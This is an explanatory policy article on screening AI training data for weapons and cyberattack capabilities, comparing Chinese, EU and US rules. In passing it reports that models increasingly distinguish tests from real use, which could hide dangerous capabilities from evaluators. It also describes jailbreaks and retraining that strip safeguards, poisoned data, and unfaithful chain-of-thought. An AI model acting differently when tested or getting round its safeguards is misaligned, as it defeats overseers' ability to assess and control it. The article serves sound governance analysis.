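# Mandatory screening of AI training data and training processes for dangerous capabilities

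## What would regulators ask developers to screen, and why?

Mandatory screening of AI training material would require companies that train AI models to check what the models learn from, and to remove or control anything that materially improves a model's ability to help someone cause mass harm. The main concerns are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks and serious cyberattacks. Some binding or recommended rules already include parts of this idea, and several AI companies say that they voluntarily filter some of their data.

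Screening means checking training material for hazardous content or effects, while filtering means removing the material that screening flags. A law would have to specify which of the two it requires, because a developer could screen its training material, keep what it flagged and restrict who may use the resulting model.

### How a model acquires its abilities

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The model acquires its abilities through training rather than being programmed by hand. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the error in the model's output and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research guided by more than 100 experts, divides this work into stages. A regulator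 could ask about different material at each stage.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model learns a broad range of facts and patterns from billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers can screen the individual documents in the dataset, such as web pages, scientific papers and files of code. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) puts a modern pretraining dataset at hundreds of millions of documents or more, so software has to do nearly all of the screening. Some developers end with a shorter stretch, called annealing or midtraining, that raises the share of high-quality and specialised text. A rule about "pretraining data" should say whether it covers that stretch, because a developer may well concentrate its scientific papers there.

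Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a set of questions with good answers or a large collection of radiological images. Developers would screen this dataset. It may be small enough for people to read, but its origin can be hard to establish. Developers increasingly use synthetic data, which an algorithm or another model generates. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so hazardous knowledge could pass to the student even if nobody had collected a hazardous document. The company that fine-tunes a model is often not the one that built it, so it may be unclear which of them would be responsible for screening.

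In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The grader that scores each attempt may be a person who rates the answers, another model, or a program that checks, for example, whether code passes its tests. The material to screen consists of the grader and the RL environment, which is made up of the task, the tools and the simulated setting. This material may contain no hazardous text. For example, a developer could give a model a practice server with a flaw in it, a command line, and a grader that awards a point whenever the model gains control of the server. Every file in that environment could be public and harmless. A screener who read only the files would miss the problem, because the model learns to break in by practising, and the grader rewards it for succeeding.

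Post-training matters more than it did a few years ago. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) and from using more computing power when the model runs. A mandate to screen only web documents would miss much of what drives these improvements.

### What makes training material hazardous

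A capability is something a model can do, and how well it can do it under given conditions. A hazardous capability is the ability to give substantial help towards mass harm. This is separate from whether the model will give that help, so a model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still be able to answer them.

A capability gain is the difference in a measured capability between a model with a given piece of training and the same model without it. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with other available resources, such as a search engine. Suppose a developer adds a chemistry textbook to its corpus, and the model shows a capability gain by scoring higher on a chemistry test. If anyone could have done just as well by borrowing the book from a library, there is almost no uplift. Uplift is closer to what regulators worry about, but a capability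 gain is what a developer can trace to a particular dataset.

A model's weapons capabilities are hard to measure directly because the test would itself be hazardous. Researchers therefore often rely on proxy evaluations, which test related but safer knowledge. One example is the multiple-choice biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used. They note that it measures factual knowledge related to biological threats, and that real assistance with a weapon may require other abilities, such as using tools or interpreting images.

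Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a research post by the AI company Anthropic, gives two examples: cybersecurity knowledge helps people patch vulnerabilities or exploit them, and virology knowledge can help them develop a vaccine or a pathogen. A screener can't tell from a virology paper which of these a future user will want to develop.

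Regulators could instead define the target by its effect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) frames filtering as removing data from the pretraining corpus if it improves undesired capabilities later on. This definition seems right and is close to the purpose of a mandate, but it is impractical to apply to individual documents because a strict test would mean training a model with and without each one. In practice, developers mostly filter by subject or wording and hope that these track the effect.

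Screening documents one at a time may miss dangerous material, because a document can matter only in combination with others. In a harmless example from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on thousands of short documents, each giving the distance between a known city and a place labelled only "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one. After fine-tuning, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about the food there. A reviewer who read the documents individually would have found nothing that gave the city away. Part of the answer wasn't even in the fine-tuning set, because the model needed its earlier knowledge of geography to use the distances.

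The researchers compare this to censoring a dangerous fact, where a developer might delete every statement of the fact and still leave hints scattered through, say, descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. They call the effect unreliable, particularly for smaller models and complex structures, and leave open whether it matters in practice. But that caution applied to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it would be unwise to assume that much newer models are equally bad at piecing together such hints.

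Even where single documents are the right unit, a screen makes mistakes. A false positive is harmless material that the screen flags as hazardous, such as a lecture on how vaccines work. Recall is the share of hazardous material that the screen catches, and precision is the share of flagged material that is hazardous. A screen that flagged every page containing the word "virus" would catch a good deal of hazardous virology, so its recall on that subject might be high, but its precision would be very low because it would also flag harmless pages, including advice about computer viruses. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of setting the balance. A classifier, which is a model that sorts text into categories, gives each document a harmfulness score, and the developer removes everything above a chosen threshold.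 Lowering the threshold generally raises recall but produces more false positives. A law that required "effective" screening without specifying recall or precision would let the developer choose the balance between them. Recall is also harder to verify than precision, since someone has to find out what the screen missed.

### The case for acting before or during training

After a model has learned something dangerous, developers can still train it to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers that block dangerous inputs and outputs. They already do both, but as Anthropic points out about its own models, these safeguards leave the knowledge in the underlying model unchanged. An attacker may reach that knowledge with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the safeguards. Someone who can retrain the model may train it to stop refusing.

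Retraining is the bigger worry with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. The developer's input and output filters are separate software, so a person running a private copy can leave them out. A hosting site can take the model down, which probably stops casual misusers, but the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Any protection against a determined user must therefore be in the weights at release.

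Screening aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the paper of the same name, argues that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses. Developers could try to remove the knowledge after training, using methods known as unlearning, but Chen and colleagues say these may not fully eliminate harmful content without impairing other capabilities. If unlearning fails, the remaining option is to retrain the model from scratch, which is extremely expensive for a leading model, so finding the material before training is much cheaper.

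*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that rules that single out models by their size or the computing power used to train them could miss a smaller model with unusually potent data, because models with the right data can perform comparably to larger ones. It proposes that risk assessments cover the data as well as the model.

Keeping a model ignorant of dangerous facts is a limited safeguard, because the model can still read them in a prompt or a search result and reason from there. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with such a search tool could look the material up directly, so the model's uplift may be small. That seems fair for a single fact, but it is less reassuring when the difficulty lies in combining many facts, which is the sort of work people use these models for.

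### The case for testing the finished model

One objection to screening data is that the law is concerned with what a model can do, and a dataset is only indirect evidence of that. Bengio and colleagues say that the relationship between the contents of training data and the capabilities that emerge is not yet fully understood. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practical settings from benign data that a filter has approved. If they can, a developer might screen its data conscientiously, pass every inspection and still release a dangerous model. A test of the finished model at least examines the model itself, including the combined effect of every stage of development.

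Screening can also remove material without improving safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls filtering "deceptively difficult", citing its cost, its errors, the damage it can do to dataset quality and the internet's many languages. Some dangerous capabilities may be impossible to separate from useful ones. Offensive hacking and defensive security, for example, rely on largely the same understanding of how software breaks, and Anthropic concedes that some abilities of this kind may be too closely tied to a model's general knowledge for any technique to remove cleanly.

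These are good reasons not to treat a clean dataset as proof of a safe model, but they are weaker reasons to rely on testing alone. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Testers who leave a model's refusals in place may measure those refusals rather than what the model can do. And by the time a model fails a test, the developer has already paid to train it. The remaining remedies are safeguards that an attacker can strip, an unlearning method of doubtful strength, or a new training run. Testing seems the better way to check whether a developer has kept dangerous capabilities out of a model, but screening is still one of the few ways to keep them out when anyone can retrain the model.

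### Other checks on training data

Developers inspect their data for many reasons unrelated to weapons. Bengio and colleagues, describing how data is prepared before training, list reducing copyright and privacy violations alongside removing dangerous knowledge. The same staff may do all of this work with similar software. A law that requires "safe" or "lawful" training data may also fail to distinguish these aims, and a developer could then comply without ever looking for hazardous capabilities. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a proposal for regulating the most advanced models, considers only training data that may contribute to dangerous capabilities, and says explicitly that datasets can be problematic in many other ways.

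The separation matters because the checks look for different properties. Content such as child sexual abuse material is illegal whatever a model learns from it. Personal data is a problem because it concerns an identifiable person, while copyright depends on who owns a work and what the owner has permitted. Poisoned data is material that someone has planted to make the model misbehave, so the check is for tampering. A peer-reviewed paper on how a virus spreads between mammals could be lawful, properly licensed, free of personal details and free of tampering, and still be among the most hazardous documents in the corpus. An abusive forum post might fail the check for illegal content but teach a model nothing about weapons.

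Quality checks can make a developer more likely to keep hazardous documents in the training data. A developer that wants a model to be good at science will favour accurate, detailed technical writing, and accuracy and detail also make a hazardous document useful to an attacker.

Capability screening overlaps somewhat with other kinds of data screening. Image generators trained on pictures of nudity can produce fake intimate images of real people, so there too lawful material gives rise to a harmful capability, though not one of mass harm. In practice, capability screening differs in how anyone would know it had worked. A copyright check has worked once the protected work is out of the dataset, but removing a virology paper achieves little if the model can piece together the same knowledge from what remains.

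## How does China's training-data standard work?

China probably has the most detailed rules of any country on screening training data. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued them in April 2025 as two national standards, which took effect on 1 November that year. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654, 2025), here called the service standard, covers public AI services as a whole, including the data behind them. *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652, 2025), here called the data standard, covers only data. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, proposed both, and Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped draft them.

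Both standards screen mainly for political and social content, and neither names weapons knowledge. They are relevant because a mandate to screen for dangerous capabilities would need many of the same steps. Both are recommended rather than mandatory, so "must" below means what a provider has to do to conform.

### From a first sample to the training run

Suppose a provider wants to train a model on a large Chinese-language chemistry forum. Before collecting anything, the provider must take a random sample of posts and check them for "illegal and unhealthy information", by hand, with keywords or with a classifier. If more than 5% of the content fails, the provider must not collect from the forum. If 30 posts out of 1,000 fail, or 3%, it may go ahead. Under the service standard, a source can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open-source dataset, so the forum passes or fails as a whole.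 Neither standard sets the sample size, so the provider chooses how many posts to check.

The provider may not collect pages that the forum's owner has closed to web crawlers, however clean they are. If it buys the posts from a data broker instead, it needs a valid contract and must review the broker's evidence about the source, quality and safety of the data. If the broker has no such evidence, the provider may not use the data.

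After collecting the posts, the provider samples them. If more than 5% of the content fails this second check, the provider may not train on any data from the forum. Repeating the check makes sense because the crawler may collect posts quite different from those in the earlier sample.

The data standard also requires varied sources. Chinese text, for example, must come from several sources, each supplying at least 1% of it. If every domain counted as a source, a provider could use at most 100 websites per language, which can't be what the drafters meant for a corpus drawn from the whole web. Presumably a provider may group websites into one source, but the standard has no rule for doing so. A provider that uses foreign data must also include a "reasonable" proportion of Chinese data in the same training batch.

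The provider must then filter all of the data, not just a sample, before training. It can use keywords, classifiers, manual spot checks or other methods, and must record what it did. The reference methods in the service standard call for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. The data standard requires separate keyword lists and classifiers for each language, which is sensible because a filter that works in Chinese may be useless in Russian.

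The final data standard is stricter than its March 2024 draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated. The draft required providers to identify risky content and record the results. The final version added the 5% limit and an explicit duty to filter all the data.

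Each item also has a record of its origin. For a forum post, this is the web address of the post or its page. The provider keeps the training data in separate, labelled batches. If the finished model later produced something alarming, an investigator could in principle search the batches for related passages and trace them back to the forum.

### What the final test measures

The filtered data must pass two checks. An assessor checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% of them must be clean. The assessor also checks at least 10% of the data by machine, using tools such as keywords and classifiers, and at least 98% of that must be clean. The service standard applies these minimums separately to text, images, audio and video, while the data standard applies them to the training data as a whole.

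A random sample of 4,000 items gives a good estimate of how common a frequent problem is. If 4% of the items in a corpus are bad, the sample will usually give a figure within about 0.6 percentage points of that, however large the corpus. But the pass marks measure only how much bad material is left in the data, not the filter's recall or precision. If exactly 5% of the items in a corpus are bad, the most that the source rules allow, a filter that removed only about a fifth of the bad items, and nothing else, would reduce that share to about 4%, enough to pass the hand check.

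The hand check is more informative than the machine check, despite its lower pass mark, because neither standard requires the assessor's tools to differ from the provider's. If the assessor reuses the classifier that filtered the data, it will flag very little, because it has already removed nearly everything it can recognise.

Neither standard limits how much harmless material a filter may remove, so a provider could pass by deleting everything that looked faintly suspicious. The service standard does limit unnecessary refusals by the finished model, which must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

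### Additional checks on fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data must meet all the requirements for pretraining data and several more. The data standard requires filtering to remove all known risky content. The assessor samples at least 10% of the filtered data or 1,000 items and expects to find none. This is stricter than a 4% allowance, although people could disagree about whether risky material that the filter missed counts as "known".

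The provider must also check that the data suit the purpose of the fine-tuning, and look for factual errors and inappropriate wording. For a specialised field such as medicine, it needs a procedure for finding misleading, invented or altered statements. If another AI service generated the data, the provider records which company ran the service, which version of the service it used and when it obtained the data. If the data are used for distillation, these records would at least let an investigator identify the teacher model. The data standard also recommends checking prompts, labelled data and distillation data against "human values", but a provider can skip this check and still conform.

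Under the service standard, people who label data can't review their own labels. If a manual sample of ordinary labelled training data contains any illegal or unhealthy information, the provider must discard the whole batch. A reviewer must approve every label meant to make the model's answers safer.

Most of these checks are meant to make the model accurate and well behaved, so they could easily approve a hazardous dataset. For example, a company might build a virology assistant using correct, well-labelled laboratory protocols for working with dangerous viruses. The dataset would suit its purpose and contain no false statements. An accuracy check might even make it more useful to an attacker by removing any protocols that don't work.

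Neither standard has rules for the tasks, tools or graders used in reinforcement learning. The service standard mentions the technique only as one way of correcting a model after monitoring finds a safety problem.

### Which risks count

Appendix A of the service standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The rules on collecting and filtering data mainly cover the 29 risks in the first four groups, and the data standard uses the same 29.

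| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, violence or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy |
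| Failure to meet the needs of particular services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in medicine or finance |

The list does not include knowledge of weapons or of how to carry out a cyberattack, though some entries could cover part of it. A provider could reasonably treat a terrorist group's bomb-making manual as promoting terrorism, endangering national security or endangering someone's health. Another entry covers any other content that laws and regulations prohibit, which would include weapons instructions if another Chinese law bans them. But a peer-reviewed paper on how a virus spreads between mammals does not promote terrorism or defame anyone, so an assessor working from this list would have no obvious reason to flag it.

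The finished model doesn't have to pass a weapons test either, so a provider could follow both standards without finding out whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent. The service standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering the 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of those risks.

The list has an openly political purpose. According to CSET's introduction to a 2024 draft of the service standard, the main aim is to prevent output that the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography, hate speech and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. The keyword requirements fit that description. The library must have at least 200 keywords for each risk in the "socialist core values" group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, with no minimum for the other groups.

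### The framework that does name weapons data

TC260's separate *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It says developers should select training data strictly to exclude "sensitive data" in these fields. This one-sentence measure is a form of capability screening, but the framework doesn't define "sensitive", set a sampling method or pass mark, or require developers to keep records. It also warns about AI-designed cyber weapons but doesn't name them among the fields whose sensitive data should be excluded.

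TC260 released version 2.0 in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, report that it keeps the call to exclude weapons data and discusses catastrophic risks in more depth. They say it may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI models inevitably absorb dual-use knowledge during training. A passage quoted by China Daily warns that extremists or terrorists could use AI capabilities to acquire weapons know-how, and even to make and use the weapons.

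Version 2.0's remedy, screening the training data, doesn't quite fit the risk. Sheehan and Singer note that the framework warns about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers, and screening wouldn't prevent those lookups.

In its September 2024 framework, TC260 asked for weapons data to be excluded, but it left that request out of two data standards that came out seven months later. Timing may be the most likely explanation. The data standard's draft dates from March 2024, and the service standard grew out of a TC260 document from that February, so the drafters had settled on a risk list before the framework existed. The omission may not mean that they decided weapons data matter less.

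China could still adopt a standard on weapons data. Sheehan and Singer say the framework is not binding, but they expect China to turn it into technical standards and regulation much faster than the United States has with its own voluntary guidance. Four months after releasing version 1.0, TC260 was already mapping out the standards needed to implement it. But Sheehan and Singer also say that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and that this is unlikely to change.

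### Legal status and enforcement

Chinese national standards marked GB are mandatory, while those marked GB/T are recommended. A commercial catalogue lists GB/T 45654 as recommended, so a company doesn't break the law just by missing the 96% mark. However, public generative AI services that could shape opinion or mobilise people must complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. GB/T 45654 lists support for filing among its uses, so providers that need a successful filing have a strong reason to follow it.

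According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 services completed national filing between April 2024 and the end of 2025, 446 of them in 2025. Another 435 applications had completed local registration, which covers products built on a model that someone else has already filed.

Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says that the CAC may take a service offline for skipping the filing, particularly if the service has many users or generates illegal content, and that app stores have to check compliance before listing a service. It gives the example of Alien Chat, whose founder is facing criminal prosecution over pornographic content that the service generated. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *China TMT* (2025), reports that enforcement on AI and online platforms intensified significantly in November and December 2025,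 just as the standards took effect.

This is good evidence that the authorities enforce the rules on filing and output, but much weaker evidence that anyone inspects training data. The MLex figures count successful filings but not refusals, and prosecutors can bring a case over pornographic chats without examining the training data. In the introduction to its 2026 translation of the service standard, CSET calls it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese industry. That doubt seems well founded, because providers can use the data standard to assess themselves, and a company racing to release its next model has little reason to look hard for problems in its own data.

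The regulatory changes of 2026 have mostly concerned what AI applications do. In April, the committee sought comments on ethical guidelines for applications, according to LexisNexis's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026). In June, the Standardization Administration of China issued a notice of plans for 29 mandatory national standards (2026). Neither data standard is among them, and the only one on AI is a set of basic security requirements for AI agents, to be completed within 18 months. A recommended standard can still become mandatory later, as one of the 29 will replace a 2024 recommended (GB/T) standard on fitting orthopaedic braces.

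### What carries over to capability screening

The record-keeping would carry over almost unchanged to screening for dangerous capabilities, because a regulator concerned about weapons would also want to know where each document came from, which batch it went into and which model generated any synthetic data. Sampling a source before collecting it and requiring separate filters for each language would also carry over. A fixed test with a stated sample size is another good idea, because an outsider with access to the data could repeat it.

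The 5% rule suits material that clusters, such as pornography, because a site with a lot of it is probably not worth having. It would not work as well for hazardous science, which is more likely to be scattered through useful archives. A microbiology archive with one dangerous paper in every thousand would pass easily, and a limit low enough to reject it would also discard the other 999 in each thousand. The 96% and 98% marks have a similar weakness, since hazardous documents may be too rare to affect the percentage.

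The hand check would also need specialists. A trained layperson can usually recognise pornography or an ethnic insult, but judging whether a protocol would help someone make a weapon takes expertise. Even a specialist could miss hints that matter only in combination if they read one item at a time.

The Chinese rules apply to whoever provides a service to the public, so a developer that released an open-weight model without running a service might fall outside both standards. A capability mandate would work better if it placed the duty on whoever trains the model.

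A government that copied this system would also copy a tool of political censorship. The same classifiers and keyword lists can remove nerve-agent recipes or criticism of a ruling party, depending on which risks they are set up to screen for. China's list of risks includes "harming the national image" and an open-ended entry for anything else the law prohibits, so officials can extend the screening without changing the standard. A mandate to screen for dangerous capabilities could avoid some of that danger if the law itself contained a short, closed list of weapons and cyberattack capabilities.

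## What do European and American rules require?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to keep serious risks under control, but it does not require them to screen training data for dangerous capabilities. A voluntary code lists data filtering as one way to control those risks. California and New York are further from a screening mandate, because their laws on advanced AI mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A developer in either place could still end up with a duty to filter data, even though the laws do not state one.

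### The AI Act's binding duties

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly any company that puts a model able to do many kinds of task on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, a provider must document how it trained and tested the model and give information to companies that build products on it. It must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models don't have to produce the documentation or inform those companies, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

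Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to include where the data came from, how the provider selected and curated them (for example, by cleaning and filtering), and any measures for detecting unsuitable sources. A provider must therefore document any filtering it does, but it can satisfy the annex without filtering if it documents that it does none.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning those whose abilities or reach could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes these as the most advanced or impactful models. The article, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers to evaluate the model, including by attacking it in tests, and to assess and mitigate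 systemic risks "including their sources".

Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, so a regulator could plausibly argue that it already applies to training data, such as a dataset full of weapons research. A provider could reasonably respond that the EU's code of practice lists sources of systemic risk in an appendix and doesn't include training data. The list consists of things like a model's cyberattack and CBRN capabilities, its tendencies and the tools it can use. But the list is open-ended, so the omission doesn't rule out the regulator's reading.

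### Where the Code of Practice mentions training data

The code of practice dates from July 2025 and has three chapters. The most relevant is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), here called the safety chapter. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake produced it, and it covers only models with systemic risk.

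The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls signing the Code voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act. Even for those that sign, the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A Wikipedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories and reports that xAI signed only the safety chapter.

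Measure 5.1 of that chapter requires signatories to put "appropriate" safety mitigations in place. These must hold up well enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and further training, given how the company releases the model. The measure lists eight examples, starting with "filtering and cleaning training data". Others include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving access only to vetted users. Signatories can use any of these or choose other mitigations.

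The measure's example of filtering has little to do with weapons. It mentions data that might give a model undesirable tendencies, "such as unfaithful chain-of-thought traces". A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and it is unfaithful if the written steps aren't the ones that led to the answer. A model trained on such traces might learn to misreport its reasoning, which is a problem with its behavior rather than its knowledge. The wording is broad enough to cover virology papers too, but a signatory that filtered only for undesirable tendencies could fairly say that it had followed the example.

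Measure 3.1 has a similar gap. It requires signatories to gather background information about each risk, using methods such as web searches, literature reviews, expert interviews and "reviews of training data". The suggested purpose of the data reviews is to find signs of poisoning or tampering, so a reviewer could pass a genuine paper on making a virus more transmissible.

A review of training data could still help, because signatories must use the information they gather to design their tests of the model. A developer that found an unusually large collection of papers on toxins in its corpus, for example, could test the finished model more thoroughly on toxins, even if it removed none of the papers. But signatories can choose other methods instead, and the chapter says only that the depth of the work should be appropriate to the risk.

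### What developers have to disclose about their data

European rules are more specific about paperwork than about filtering. Three documents could reveal something about what a developer removed from its training data.

| Document | Who prepares it | Who can see it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training content | Every provider of a general-purpose model | Anyone | Main data sources, and measures for avoiding or removing illegal content |
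| Model Documentation Form | Providers that choose it as their way of documenting a model under the Code | EU and national authorities on request, with some parts for companies that build on the model | Data selection and curation, and any methods for detecting unsuitable sources |
| Safety and Security Model Report | Signatories of the safety chapter | The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models | Training method and data in outline, and every safety mitigation |

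Providers must publish the summary using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template has a section on removing content that is illegal under EU law, in particular child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copyrighted works. A terrorist group's bomb-making manual would presumably count as illegal content, but a lawful virology paper would not. The section also excludes "data selection practices", such as choosing data to make the model more capable, although those choices may be what brings in hazardous science.

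A provider must also list at least the top 10% of the domain names it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. An outsider might learn from this list that a provider had scraped a microbiology archive, but not whether it had then removed the dangerous papers. The provider gives the total size of its text data only in broad bands, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It doesn't have to disclose the exact mix of sources.

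The summary covers every stage of training. A provider that trained its model on another model's outputs must name that model if it is on the market, and must give some information about it if it isn't. This includes cases where an AI model supplied the feedback in reinforcement learning (RL). But the template has no specific field for the tasks, tools or graders of an RL environment, so a developer could complete it without mentioning that its model had been trained to break into servers.

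Providers were slow to publish these summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found only five by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty took effect. None came from a major provider, even though many major providers had released updated models. The Commission couldn't yet penalise anyone, so the count is weak evidence of how companies behave now.

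The *Model Documentation Form* comes closer to addressing hazardous content. One field covers methods, "if any", for detecting unsuitable data sources, and its examples are illegal content, abusive imagery and unlawfully processed personal data. The list is open-ended, so a developer could also describe a filter for weapons-related data there. However, the form defines unsuitability by the model's intended uses, so a virology dataset would look suitable for a biology assistant.

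Providers can document the same information in another format, but the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to keep it for ten years after the model goes on the market. To see it, authorities have to request particular items, and they can ask only for what they strictly need.

The Model Report is the most useful of the three documents. Under Measure 7.1, signatories must outline how they developed the model, "including its training method and data", and how this differs from their other models. Measure 7.3 requires them to describe every safety mitigation, how it meets Measure 5.1, and its limitations. A company that filtered out weapons data would have to report the filter here and, under Measure 10.1, keep a more detailed description that the AI Office can request.

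However, a signatory does not have to report the filter's recall or precision, or keep a list of what it removed. It also does not have to explain why it left a particular dataset unfiltered, as long as it can justify its claim that the model's overall risk is acceptable. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, so a regulator who found the filtering inadequate would be asking the company to fix a model it had already trained.

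### How an example could become an obligation

Filtering could become compulsory in practice because the safety chapter requires signatories to keep risks at an acceptable level. Every signatory must consider the risk that its model significantly lowers the barriers to a CBRN attack or a large-scale cyberattack. For each of these risks, it must define measurable levels of model capability, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back or add protections, and then assess the risk again.

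Signatories' choice of protections is also partly limited. An opening recital says that appropriate measures will often have to at least match the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and practice, which goes beyond what providers already accept as best practice. So if researchers showed that filtering worked clearly better than the alternatives, a signatory might have to adopt it before most of its competitors did.

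A company might want to release the weights of a model that could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Once the weights were public, users could remove the model's filters and refusals, and limiting access to vetted users would no longer work. The company couldn't ignore these problems, because Measure 5.1 mentions both fine-tuning attacks and the company's release strategy. It would have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model, remove it afterwards in a way that survives retraining, or not release the weights. If filtering the training data worked well enough, it would be close to an obligation for this company.

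A company that offered the same model only through its own servers would have a much better case for relying on other protections, because it could block dangerous questions, monitor accounts and withdraw access. The Code also recognises alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, and it encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". This favours a precise filter over one that removes most biology from the training data.

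The weakest part of this route to an obligation is that companies set their own capability levels and criteria for acceptable risk. They must justify both, but a company with lenient criteria might conclude that its model was safe enough without filtering. The AI Office would then have to challenge the criteria before it could argue that the data needed filtering.

Timing is another difficulty, because a signatory can finish its full risk assessment just before release, long after it has chosen its pretraining data. But it must also run lighter tests during development, estimate when its future models will pass the highest capability level it has reached so far, and act when it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. A company that expects its next model to cross a biological threshold should therefore consider filtering its data before pretraining starts. Under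 the existing rules, this is probably the AI Office's best opportunity to press a company to screen its data.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the possible enforcement measures. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish the training summary for models that were on the market before August 2025.

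The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives incorrect or misleading information, refuses access to a model, or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. It must hear the provider first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

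Failing to filter training data isn't an offence in itself. The Commission would have to prove a breach of the Act, such as a provider's failure to mitigate a systemic risk, and the outcome could easily depend on whether some other protection was good enough. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code. It would be much simpler to punish a provider that told the AI Office it had filtered its data when it hadn't.

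The Commission's notice on the template says that the AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the public summary of its training data correctly, but won't assess the data work by work or check whether the provider used specific content. These duties fall mostly on the original developer. A second *General FAQ* from the Commission explains that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases.

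### California and New York

The closest American equivalent to Article 55 is California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and secure their models. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not require them to screen training data or to address such screening in their frameworks.

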